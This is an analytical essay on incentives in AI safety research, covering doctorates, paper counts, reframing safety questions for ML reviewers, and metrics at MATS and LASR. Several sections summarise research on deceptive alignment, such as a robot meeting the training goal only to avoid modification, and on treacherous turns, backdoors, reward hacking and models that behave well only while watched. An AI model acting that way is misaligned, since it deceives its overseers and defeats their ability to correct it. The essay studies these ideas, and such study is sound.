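With citations this concentrated, working on a popular topic does not guarantee being cited. A student who writes the 3,000th paper on detecting malicious prompts will probably end up in the bottom half by citations. The rewards are largest for someone who writes an early paper that becomes the standard reference. A neglected catastrophic-risk question could in principle offer that opportunity, if many researchers later take it up, but a student needs a job within about five years, and the question may still be neglected then. A topic that has just begun to grow is safer, which gives ambitious students a reason to crowd into the same few topics at the same time.

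### Whether safety researchers should do a doctorate

Since a doctorate exposes students to all these pressures, safety researchers disagree about whether to do one. In 2024 Adam Gleave argued that it should be the default for people who want to become research leads, meaning people who generate research ideas, choose among them and decide how to respond to results. He did not recommend it for most other jobs in safety. Someone who mainly wants to run experiments well would learn faster as an engineer on a good team.

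Gleave's main reason was feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell within a meeting whether it is promising. A student who discusses an idea with her adviser every week therefore learns to judge ideas much faster than someone working alone. A doctorate also offers three to five years of funding, which is enough to try two or more ambitious projects if the adviser allows it. Independent researchers are also free to choose their projects but rarely have a mentor, while companies and safety non-profits often assign people to an existing research plan.

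He accepted much of the criticism of academic incentives. He thought a doctorate teaches students to get research ideas to work but does little to teach them to judge whether the results matter for safety, and that many students waste their freedom on low-risk, incremental projects. But he thought pressure to publish was useful in one respect, because it teaches people to explain and defend their work to machine learning researchers outside the safety community.

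Several readers disagreed. One thought that many doctoral programs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes encourage fraud. Gleave agreed that students should avoid advisers who do this, but said that even an ordinary program teaches habits he often found missing from safety research by people without that training. His examples were comparing a method with a simple baseline, repeating an experiment with different random starting points, and reporting the uncertainty in the results.

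Other readers thought he underrated the alternatives. OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without doctorates, and one reader had joined OpenAI without even an undergraduate degree after publishing papers independently, but warned against generalizing from an unusual case. Another said programs such as MATS show that many experienced researchers are willing to mentor newcomers. The reply was that MATS mentoring is temporary, and good judgement may take years to develop. A third reader supported doctorates but worried that professors willing to supervise safety research were leaving for companies. The ICLR data give this worry some support. Among academics who were neither students nor postdocs, having a paper accepted raised the chance of moving to one of the six big firms by about two percentage points.

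How much a student gives up by doing a doctorate depends heavily on its topic. A student who works on safety throughout gives up little, because she is already doing the research. One reader with a doctorate in a field related to psychology said they had spent less than 1% of their time developing and evaluating research programs, and thought that five years on an unrelated topic would be mostly wasted.

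The sharpest disagreement was over timing. Gleave wrote that if transformative AI were ten years away, a student starting a five-year doctorate would have about five years to contribute after finishing. A reader objected that "within ten years" could mean next year. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible future, and that a doctorate could be worthwhile if it made someone's later work, say, three times as good.

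Whether the doctorate is worthwhile depends on how soon transformative AI is likely to arrive and how much the doctorate would improve the student's work. Suppose that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it has not arrived already, that there is a 50% chance of it within ten years, and that safety research is useful only before then. The student has a 71% chance of finishing a five-year doctorate in time. If she does, she can expect as many useful years ahead of her as when she started, because the yearly risk has not changed. The doctorate is therefore worthwhile if it makes her later work at least 1.4 times as good (1/0.71), even if she does nothing useful while studying. If there is a 50% chance within three years instead, she has only a 31% chance of finishing in time, and her work would have to become 3.2 times as good. Both thresholds are lower if she does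 useful safety research during the doctorate, and higher if work done now matters more than work done later.

### What a paper count is worth in 2026

AI has made it easy to produce a long list of papers. In 2025, Amato and colleagues suspected that counting publications was contributing to a rise in submissions written largely by AI, along with plagiarism and groups of reviewers who collude to accept each other's work. They warned that someone could build a record that looks impressive out of dubious work.

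AI-written papers can now be good, so a hiring committee can no longer assume that eight good papers represent years of a candidate's work. It has to ask what the candidate contributed to each.

Conference acceptance is still harder to get than a preprint, but it does not solve the problem. Someone who submitted 20 papers of average quality to ICLR, the most it allows, would expect five acceptances at an acceptance rate of about 25%. Luo's median AI candidate had led about that many papers in an entire career. Most people who mass-produce papers will do worse than average, and a committee would notice an odd record. But a candidate with three acceptances from a year of AI-assisted work may look much like one who spent three years on them. Citations can be inflated in the same way, since every additional paper cites others.

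Committees can respond by reading a candidate's best two papers, as Friedman and Schneider recommended, and questioning her about them during the job talk. That would help a researcher who has few publications but one deep argument about AI risk. Committees may instead rely more on letters, which favor people with well-known advisers and would hurt newcomers from safety non-profits. It is too early to tell which response will prevail, because Luo's candidates interviewed in 2024–2025 and the job histories that Miserocchi and colleagues used end in 2023.

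Conceptual research is at a particular disadvantage here. A mathematician can submit code that verifies an AI-assisted proof, and an experimenter can release the data, but there is no comparable way to check an AI-written argument about future systems.

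## How safety questions are reworded for machine learning reviewers

When an argument about future AI would be hard to get through review, a researcher can often turn it into an experiment. Suppose a doctoral student worries that future AI systems trained to win human approval will learn to mislead the people who judge them, and that nobody will notice until the systems control something vital. She has no such system to test, so to publish a paper on the idea she would typically choose an existing system, identify a failure she can measure, and soften or drop the long-term motivation.

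She might choose a language model trained to write summaries that human raters like. This keeps her worry about the training method, which rewards the model for pleasing the rater whether or not the summary is accurate. It may lose her worry about the model's abilities. She feared a system that understands its judges and plans around them, but this model could make errors that please raters without understanding who is judging it.

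Next she needs a number, such as how often raters prefer a summary with a factual error to an accurate one, so that she can compare remedies and other people can check her results. But the number covers only errors that someone can identify. A summary that gives readers a false impression using only true sentences would count as a success. If other teams compete to lower the error rate, they have little reason to work on anything it misses.

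A researcher studying misleading summaries could open the paper's introduction with loss of control or with the trouble that unreliable summaries cause in newsrooms, and the experiment would be the same. The choice matters later, when readers who know only about the newsroom problem decide what counts as a solution. A filter that catches 99% of misleading summaries would work well for a newsroom, but it offers much less protection against a system that searches for the 1% that get through.

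### Research agendas from 2016 to 2021

In 2016 many AI researchers did not want to discuss long-term risk. Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on such risks, watched all four of that summer's White House workshops on AI. Conn reported in *Transcript* (2016) that speakers insisted on discussing only short-term issues, but when they described their own research, they raised problems of control and transparency that also apply to advanced AI.

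That June, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had offered these researchers a way to work on safety without discussing superintelligence. They wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behavior that designers did not intend, and argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss them productively. Their running example was an office cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

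- It knocks over a vase because its instructions mention only the cleaning (negative side effects).
- It covers up messes so that it cannot see them (reward hacking).
- It throws away something valuable because it cannot keep asking people what they want to keep (scalable oversight).
- It tries out a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It uses harsh chemicals in an office because they worked in a factory (distributional shift).

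*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggests experiments on the problems it describes. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he described most earlier discussion as "very hypothetical and speculative".

Dario Amodei was still concerned with the long-term question. In the interview that Conn published, he said that the same problems in a system more powerful than humans would lead to some of the scenarios described by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence. He was pleased with how people had received the paper, including Oren Etzioni, a prominent skeptic of long-term AI risk. Amodei thought that skeptics had mainly disliked how vague the subject was, and that his paper posed the problem so that "you can actually sit down and write a paper on it".

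This is close to a claim that the rewording made the topic publishable. But Amodei also preferred experiments because he thought researchers learn fastest when they can test a suspected problem, find that it is only partly real, and try again. The reworded questions were probably the ones he most wanted to study, so the rewording changed his topic little, if at all.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. One of several reasons they suggested was that most work relevant to human survival also bears on smaller safety and ethics problems, so researchers tend to use those problems to explain it concretely. Critch and Krueger called this "a feature, not a bug", because shared problems can lead to useful collaborations.

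"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" is explicit about extinction risk. For each of its 29 research directions, it explains how the work might help prevent human extinction and what harm it might do. It could be this explicit because it was written for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject. It also warns that a safety technique could work on today's systems but fail on more powerful ones, giving people a false sense of security in the meantime. A researcher who leaves more powerful systems out of her paper is less likely to ask whether her technique would work on them.

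*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) again addressed a mainstream audience. It defined the field as machine learning research that makes adopting the technology more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", and illustrated it with tilted stop signs, malware and overconfident forecasts.

Dan Hendrycks explained the approach in the Alignment Newsletter. He wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and he did not expect philosophical arguments about alignment to persuade them. He hoped to attract them with interesting problems and to make safety work prestigious. The paper therefore avoids the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can), which he considered a nonstarter for most academics. He and his co-authors mostly hinted at existential risk or used the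 phrase "permanent catastrophe".

In the same comment, Hendrycks listed how each problem in the paper relates to existential risk. One is backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker plants in a model. The paper's example is a face recognition system that controls entry to a building and lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. Hendrycks' underlying concern was a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is in a position to stop obeying. In both cases a system that has seemed safe suddenly changes its behavior, so a method for finding hidden behavior might help with both.

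An experimenter who plants a backdoor knows its trigger and can check whether a detector finds it. The same test doesn't work for a system that waits for its own opportunity, because nobody planted a trigger and there may be no single trigger to find. A student who knows backdoors only as a security problem could build an excellent detector for triggers such as jewelry and have no reason to ask whether it would catch anything else.

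Hendrycks was trying to recruit a whole field rather than get one paper past reviewers, but his comment is unusually direct evidence that safety researchers have left out their main reasons because they expected readers to dismiss them.

Authors do not always have to reword safety questions for reviewers. ICLR accepted *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), whose introduction is openly about AGI and its serious risks. The wording does differ between versions. A preprint defines the alignment problem as ensuring that AI systems pursue goals that match human values or interests instead of undesirable ones. The conference version describes the "technical alignment problem" of how to give an AI system a set of goals that someone has specified only informally. That sounds more like engineering, and it leaves aside whose values the goals should match. The authors may have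 changed the wording for reasons unrelated to reviewers.

### From learned optimization to a mouse in a maze

The idea that a trained system may pursue a goal nobody intended can change a lot between an argument and an experiment. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues set out the argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). In training, an algorithm adjusts a neural network until it scores well on an objective the developers chose. This is a search, and the resulting network might sometimes carry out a search of its own, comparing possible plans and picking the one that best serves some goal. The developers did not choose that goal, which could match the training objective throughout training and diverge from it afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues used the term "inner alignment problem" for the task of making the two match.

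"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a thought experiment in which a system is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes, and every door happens to be red. The system is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. It might go to the doors, or it might go just as skillfully to the red objects.

Their greatest concern was deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the training objective and meets it only to avoid being modified. In their example, a robot makes five runs through a small grid. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. The first two runs are training, and if the robot goes anywhere but A in either of them, the developers will change its goal to A. If it heads for B on the first run, it gets there once and never again. If it goes to A in both training runs, the developers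 leave its goal alone and it can go to B in the remaining three. A robot that knew all this would go to A until training ended.

Hubinger and colleagues thought this could happen only if a system met three conditions. Its goal had to extend beyond the next change to the network. It had to know that training selects for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. And it had to expect the threat of modification to end.

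None of this included the results that a machine learning conference expects. Langosco, Koch and colleagues provided some in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which ICML published. They trained agents to play simple arcade-style games using reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for what it achieves. In one game, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese. It trained on many different computer-generated mazes, but the cheese was always in the upper right corner.

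The researchers then put the cheese in random places. The mouse ignored it and ran to the upper right corner. Its ability to get through a maze had carried over to the new situation, but the intended goal had not. During training, going to the corner had earned exactly the same reward as finding the cheese, and the mouse had learned to go to the corner. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese in random spots within larger and larger regions around the corner. This helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

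In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent would follow color or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to follow color more than shape. In another game, the coin was always at the far end of the level during training. The agent learned to run to the far end, and it often ran past the coin when the researchers moved it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

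These experiments closely match the thought experiment about red doors. They do not test whether the agent has an internal goal in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues meant, because Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behavior. Let τ be a record of what a system does in a new environment. They calculate how likely τ would be for a system pursuing some goal:

A(τ) = Σ P(τ | R) × w(R), summed over possible goals R.

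They also calculate how likely it would be for a system that simply follows a fixed rule:

D(τ) = Σ P(τ | d) × v(d), summed over possible rules d.

The weights w and v reflect how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and A(τ) is greater than D(τ) on average, meaning that it does badly at the task but seems to be competently pursuing something else.

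The definition can be applied without knowing what happens inside the network, and it also covers systems that run on habits instead of plans. But Hubinger and colleagues cared about internal search because they expected a system that plans toward a goal to keep pursuing it in unfamiliar situations, where a set of habits might break down. Two systems that behave identically in a maze can still differ in this way.

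The experiments leave out deceptive alignment, because the mouse cannot represent that it is in training, let alone wait for training to end. In the maze, moving the cheese around during training makes the mouse more likely to learn the right goal. A deceptively aligned system would go to the cheese wherever it was, to avoid being modified. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that long, varied training could even make deception more likely, by teaching a system exactly what its developers want before it shares their aim. Someone who knew the idea only from the 2022 experiments might therefore be too optimistic about varied training.

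The mouse example reflected the limits of the systems available at the time. Language models can now process descriptions of their own training, so researchers can run experiments on deception that were impossible with an arcade game agent. When present-day systems have more of the abilities that worry people, researchers lose less by studying one of them.

The ICML paper kept the long-term motivation of an earlier version by the same group, which Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey presented as *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The earlier version uses "objective robustness" for what the ICML paper calls goal generalization. In its 2021 preprint, the researchers left a formal definition to future work. They wrote in a broader impact statement that capable agents with misaligned objectives "could be catastrophic when deployed in the real world", and that they hoped concrete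 demonstrations would make the risk more tangible to machine learning researchers.

The ICML version had a new title, the formal definition, and a test of that definition in a small grid world. Its introduction also included a paragraph on advanced AI that might deceive its operators, seek power and resist being shut down, which could lead to human disempowerment. The group made the question more technical but still explained why they were asking it. The paper was accepted, so the reviewers evidently did not consider this grounds for rejection, but one paper is not enough to tell how often reviewers object to such paragraphs or how many authors leave them out to be safe.

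### Training on human feedback

Safety research can also lose its original motivation when it becomes useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues published a prototype of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People often cannot write down exactly what they want from an AI system, but they can say which of two attempts they prefer. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the system to score well according to those predictions.

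Safety researchers saw reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a partial answer to the danger of giving a powerful system the wrong objective. It also solved a more immediate problem for companies, because large language models had many abilities but it took skill to get them to use those abilities on request. By 2023, RLHF was a key part of how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta trained their chatbots. A researcher could now improve the method, measure the improvement by how often people preferred the new outputs, and publish the result without having considered the risk of human extinction.

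In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it to produce actions that humans rate highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble and perhaps fail completely, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an action and a treacherous turn might cause harm before anyone could respond. But he thought researchers needed to get a basic method working before they could make progress on better ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* quotes him calling it a "basic solution" that would help people work on harder problems such as debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge.

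Christiano did not think that every improvement to RLHF counted as progress on alignment. He wanted alignment researchers to work on real alignment problems and to reject any vague association between RLHF and alignment. That standard is hard for a busy reviewer to apply, because it is easy to see that a method raises human preference scores but much harder to judge whether it would help with a system that outsmarts its raters.

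One of critics' two main objections is that the research sped up AI development by making ChatGPT possible. A commenter on Christiano's post thought it plausible that ChatGPT had brought in $10 billion of investment. A guess in the same discussion put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so ChatGPT's share would have been 2% to 5%. How much of that share to blame on RLHF depends on what companies would have done without it. They could have trained models on good answers written by people, but one comment was that this works less well. Another was that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because the underlying models were much weaker. If so, a successful product would probably have come along without RLHF.

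David Krueger and others also object that RLHF does little to make AI trustworthy. It trains a system to produce what raters approve of, so high scores are evidence of approval, and training rewards any errors the raters miss. Nobody can tell from high scores what the system would do in a situation unlike any the raters saw. A company can sell a chatbot that is usually helpful and fix problems as customers find them, but someone who fears losing control of AI needs good evidence about what a system would do on the rare occasion when it could do serious harm and get away with it.

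This objection is compatible with most of what Christiano wrote, since he also expected simple RLHF to be inadequate. The main disagreement is over whether people who took up the basic method went on to work on the harder problems. Companies had a strong commercial reason to improve the parts that made their products better, and much less reason to work on the rest. Conference reviewers may have reinforced this, but commercial demand would explain the popularity of RLHF without them. The case is therefore better evidence that work on a safety topic can move away from its original purpose than that publication incentives were the cause.

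### Adding methods to satisfy reviewers

Rewording can also create extra work. The clearest accounts of this come from researchers in AI for social impact, who build systems with hospitals, charities and government agencies for people with few resources. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 of these researchers between March and August 2025 for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*.

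One participant recalled that early on there was nowhere to publish such projects, so researchers had to "smuggle" the field work into a conventional AI conference by writing a paper about a new method and presenting the field work as an application. Reviewers gave the application little weight, so the participant put a lot of effort into "unnecessary methodological improvements" to things that were not very useful. One of the study's authors had similarly added trivial theorems about how hard a problem is for a computer to solve, because traditionally minded reviewers expected theory.

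Students were under particular pressure. Another participant said that a doctoral student's peers can publish about three papers a year, while a student who tries to get a system into use may spend months on engineering with no clear way to turn it into a paper. Majumdar and colleagues concluded that researchers often set aside valuable projects for ones that are easier to publish.

The interviews show that some researchers knowingly change their papers to satisfy reviewers, but they don't show how many. Majumdar and colleagues emailed people who had published at social-impact venues or tracks and interviewed those who replied, so they would have missed anyone who gave up before publishing there. Most participants worked at universities in richer countries.

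Field workers already have a real system and real users, and they learned nothing from adding theorems. But a safety researcher who has only an argument may learn a great deal from having to build an experiment, as Amodei expected and as the maze results suggest. Safety researchers who evaluate existing systems are more like the field workers, because they meet reviewers who want an "algorithmic contribution", the complaint from the 2022 discussion of academic careers. A student who has found that raters prefer misleading summaries may spend another six months on an algorithm that slightly reduces the problem, because she thinks reviewers will not accept the finding alone.

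## What safety funders and training programs count

Students frustrated with conference reviewers can apply to AI safety training programs and funds, whose leaders care more about catastrophic risk than most reviewers do. But these leaders also have to choose whom to support and later show that the money did some good. Papers and citations are among their main evidence, along with jobs in the field and the opinions of senior researchers.

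### What MATS reports

By September 2026, 631 researchers had taken part in MATS. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* credits them with more than 220 papers, over 19,000 citations and an organizational h-index of 59. It also says that 75% of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and lists their employers, the organizations they founded and the research agendas they helped develop.

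MATS's publication figures have risen fast. It advertised 115 papers, 5,200 citations and an h-index of 32 when recruiting for its ninth program, and 150 papers, 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37 for its tenth, in summer 2026. Since then the number of papers has grown by about half, while citations have more than doubled. Many of the new citations probably went to older papers. Total citations and an h-index also can only go up, and both would keep rising for years if MATS stopped doing research, so they are a poor guide to whether recent fellows are doing better work than earlier ones.

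Alumni surveys give a fuller picture. In 2024, MATS asked alumni of its first four programs (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023) what they had done since, and 72 (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control (ways to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Sixty-eight percent had published alignment research, most commonly as LessWrong posts (45%).

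Alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply to the survey. If none of the nonrespondents worked on alignment, the share of alumni doing so would drop from 78% to about 36%. The true share is presumably somewhere in between. MATS also asked whether the publications would have happened without the program, and 78% of respondents answered "possibly" or "probably" not, though they could only guess.

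More recent figures come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's application records, mentors' ratings and a second alumni survey from 2025. Of the 106 alumni whose answers the analysts used, about two thirds reported a publication since the program and about a third a paper at a top conference. Asked in the same survey what MATS had done for them, 32 people mentioned research or technical skills and 30 a stronger résumé. The survey was voluntary and probably attracted the more successful alumni.

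The analysts also counted how many fellows had published since taking part, using a record that did not rely on survey replies. Some fellows continue into an extension after the main program. The extension lasted four months in 2024 and now lasts six to twelve months.

| Program | Published, main program only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 |
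| 6th (summer 2024) | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 |
| 7th (winter 2024–25) | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 |
| 8th (summer 2025) | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 |

Among MATS fellows who stayed for an extension, 75% had published, compared with 59% of those who did not stay. The extension gave them more time to finish, but MATS also picks who gets one, so some of the gap would exist even without the extra time. The analysts call publication "a narrow outcome" that misses other kinds of impact.

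### What counts in an application

About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 program. Around 600 reached the final stage, where mentors reviewed them, and about 120 got offers. For applicants to the empirical track, who do machine learning experiments, a language model scored each application against a rubric. According to the analysis, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Half of the technical execution score was for machine learning engineering, and the rest was for software engineering and mathematics.

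MATS also reduced the research skills score for applicants whose experience was outside the project area, multiplying it by 0.85 for adjacent work and by 0.6 for distant work. With the lowest multiplier, a physicist who would otherwise score 8 out of 10 for research gets 4.8, which lowers her overall score by 1.6 points. This is a sensible way to find people who can be productive within twelve weeks, but it favors those who already do similar work. Theory and policy have separate tracks, so a philosopher might not face the same formula.

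Safety funders and training programs also count publications. For the eighth and ninth programs, reviewers scored each applicant's publication record, and this score predicted who would publish afterwards better than any other part of the application. The analysts recommend keeping it. But people who have already published can be expected to publish again, and this doesn't show that their research is more useful.

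Mentors rated fellows on their skill in the field, how well they carried out research, their knowledge of AI safety and their commitment to its aims. In three programs, application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in these ratings, and no single feature was a strong predictor in all three. Ratings on the four measures mostly rose and fell together, so mentors may have formed one general impression of each fellow.

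MATS's experience with CodeSignal, a standard programming test, suggests that relying on easy measures is risky. Applicants with high scores were much more likely to get in, but among those admitted, scores had almost no relationship to mentors' ratings. This may be partly because most people who got in had done well on the test, so their scores varied little. The analysts still advise MATS to drop the test or give it less weight.

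MATS also asks applicants to rank various risks from AI and scores them by how closely their ranking matches a reference ordering, a measure conference reviewers would not use. The purpose is to find people who want to work on AI safety for the right reasons, but the measure could also count against someone who has thought hard about the subject and reached an unusual conclusion.

Most fellows who get through this process are experimenters. In *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*, someone from MATS writes that the program places people in safety jobs "predominantly as 'Iterators'", MATS's term for researchers good at running and refining experiments. The proportion of "Connectors", who link theory to experiments and start new lines of research, seems to have fallen. The writer thinks their number has still generally grown, because the program is larger and MATS tries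 to choose mentors with varied research interests.

### Other programs, and the funders behind them

Papers are even more central to LASR Labs, a 13-week program in London. Fellows spend the first week studying possible projects and saying which they prefer. They then work in teams of three or four, and every team has to write a paper and either post it as a preprint or submit it to a workshop or conference. LASR tells applicants that this will give them a published result and evidence that they can do research. In 2024, all five LASR papers got into NeurIPS workshops, and in 2025, three LASR papers appeared at the main NeurIPS conference.

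LASR requires every project to address existential risk through a concrete threat model. It also tells applicants that two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and that choosing the question is often the most important decision. But fellows get only one week to choose a project, followed by twelve weeks to carry it out.

MATS recently set up a program with fewer demands of this kind, the MATS Residency, which will support up to 30 researchers a year for 6 to 24 months. MATS puts the quality and seriousness of people's work above titles and formal publications, and promises that residents can take risks "without fear of unconventional outcomes". Residents still have to finish with a substantial body of work that others can review. The program is also for experienced researchers who already have a body of work, so it is of little use to newcomers. MATS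 still opens the announcement with its publication record, saying that its researchers have co-authored more than 215 papers with over 17,000 citations.

Funders have much of their influence before anyone writes a paper. To join the 2024 MATS extension, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a research plan that experienced reviewers rated highly, and outside funding. According to MATS, this funding usually came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, or from Coefficient Giving. A fellow with no papers could therefore continue if they had a persuasive plan and a grantmaker agreed to fund them.

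Funders also affect which topics are available to fellows. The number of fellows MATS can admit depends on its income, which depends partly on how much funders like its mentors, and mentors tend to offer projects in their own area. For its winter 2024–25 program, MATS heard from 87 prospective mentors who wanted 223 fellows in total, but it expected to have room for 80. It wanted to choose among them by asking a range of experts how good the research directions were. Those experts probably influence what a fellow works on more than any later count of papers does.

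### Why programs fall back on papers

Programs care most about how much each project reduces the risk of catastrophe. But if no catastrophe happens, nobody can tell which research helped to prevent one, or whether one was ever going to happen. Even early signs of impact take time to appear, and MATS considered it difficult to judge the impact of a fellow's research and career until three to twelve months after the program.

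Experts often disagree about which research is best, so asking them is an imperfect alternative. The best evidence comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether AI models could judge safety research proposals and collected human judgments for comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for experiments, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers rating each one. They first worked alone, then discussed their ratings in pairs and revised them.

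Before these discussions, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After the discussions, Baig and colleagues compared the revised ratings with those of the other pair of researchers and found 49% agreement. Agreement was 68% when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, but this was true of only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

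For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a confident researcher had rated one proposal at least two points above the other. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time on these pairs. This figure applies to unusually clear choices, but grantmakers also have to decide close calls.

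In 17% of the disagreements that researchers discussed, one researcher had misread the proposal. More careful reading would not settle the 23% in which they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, or the 21% in which they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

The 53% may not generalize to grantmaking. One commenter on *TASTE* estimated that each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, whereas grantmakers can take longer and ask applicants questions. The same model wrote all the proposals, so many may have been about equally good, and experts would presumably find it easier to pick out a brilliant proposal among bad ones. On the other hand, every proposal was for an experiment, and experts might disagree even more about conceptual research, where there is less to check.

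AI models cannot yet replace human experts in choosing between proposals. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the 92 pairs.

A published paper shows that people with no stake in a program judged its work favorably, which is evidence the program cannot easily produce for itself. The NeurIPS experiments showed that these judgments are unreliable for any one paper. Good and bad luck will mostly cancel out for a program with 200 papers, but not for a fellow with one. Averaging over many papers does not correct for bias, so if reviewers consistently mark down conceptual research, a program that supports a lot of it will still look worse.

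Citations have similar problems. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) measured research taste, the ability to choose good projects, by how quickly papers gather citations, but they suspected this measure was flawed.

### How a count can steer a short project

A MATS fellow might want to know whether tests can catch an AI system that behaves well only while people are watching. She could try an existing detection method on several openly available models and have results by week eight. Or she could try to work out what any test can establish about a system that can detect that it is being tested, though that might take six months and come to nothing. She and her mentor may both think the second project is more important, but she can show the first to an employer in week twelve.

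At the end of the winter 2023–24 MATS program, more than 60% of fellows considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment. During the extension that followed, many told MATS that the extension was often the only stage at which they produced legible work.

The most direct evidence of steering also comes from that extension. It ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024, and the NeurIPS deadline on 22 May fell about seven weeks in. The deadline for an ICML workshop on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, was a week later. MATS said such deadlines tend to be important for fellows and "shape their approach and focus". It did not present this as a problem, and planned to keep encouraging fellows to publish and "emphasizing legible outputs". It thought many would benefit from planning their projects around conference deadlines. Its research managers now offer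 help with conference submissions.

About 75% of these fellows published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. MATS reports that 57% had a peer-reviewed paper, but it describes this figure in one place as a share of all fellows and in another as a share of those who published, which would make it about 43% of all fellows. Only 18 of the 36 fellows took part in the follow-up survey.

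None of this shows that deadlines changed anyone's topic. "Approach and focus" could refer to which experiments to run, or to when to stop experimenting and start writing. The fellows had already spent ten weeks on their research and had needed a good research plan to continue, so a May deadline was more likely to narrow a project than to replace it. Fellows choose their topic earlier, when they pick a mentor. They may already be thinking about papers then, but MATS has not reported whether they are.

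A short program would favor quick projects even if it did not count output, because six months of work does not fit into twelve weeks. Counting output adds a reason to prefer a finished paper over an honest report that the question was harder than expected. A program could reduce this pressure by accepting output that takes less work to produce. MATS's early fellows seem to have had that freedom, since they published most often on LessWrong.

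### Should grants depend on publishable work?

Some people think safety researchers have had too much of that freedom. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, posted a stylized version of his conversations with safety researchers outside universities. He had urged them to write up their work properly and try to publish it in machine learning venues, where people they didn't know might have useful expertise. According to Transformer's summary, they replied that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. Krueger concluded that they had an incentive problem and that their funding should be conditional on legible outputs.

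Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that if a researcher doesn't publish, anyone who wants to work on the same topic has to come and talk to her, and nobody with more experience is likely to show that she was wrong. Several readers rejected this, pointing out that anyone can read a forum post for free and that someone who posts an idea without publishing it formally risks losing credit for it. Krueger replied that he was describing the effect of not publishing and was not accusing anyone of bad motives.

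The most substantial objection came from a researcher who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it. The researcher thought that getting results into a machine learning conference would cut the useful work of some people and projects by half or more, and by much more if it changed what they chose to work on. The researcher argued that technical fields need specialists who mostly write for each other, and that academics such as Krueger would bring the best ideas to a wider audience anyway. The researcher had also reached outsiders by reading neuroscientists' papers closely and talking to them. Some of the neuroscientists said that nobody except their collaborators and reviewers had read the paper so carefully before.

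A reader who sided with Krueger answered that most of the benefit of a publication goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. Researchers can also easily believe they are making progress when they are repeating earlier work, which reviewers would quickly point out. Few people contact strangers as energetically as the objector did, and a newcomer without a doctorate may struggle to be taken seriously until she has work that others can easily judge.

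Suppose a researcher can write either four good forum posts or two conference papers in a year. Making her grant conditional on papers is then worthwhile only if a paper does at least twice as much good as a post, because it reaches more people or because reviewers catch its mistakes. A single rule for all grantees would ignore how much the extra work of writing a paper varies between researchers. For someone who already runs experiments, it may be much less than in this example, so the condition would barely slow her down. For someone with a conceptual argument about future AI, it may be much more, since she has to find an experiment or a theorem before she can begin the paper.

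Posting preprints might be a compromise. Participants disagreed about how much work this involves. Some thought the best forum posts already look enough like papers, while others believed arXiv's moderators would reject anything short of a serious research effort. One person had helped turn two pieces of forum research into preprints. Both needed a lot of rewriting and expansion, but the person thought the work was clearly worth it.

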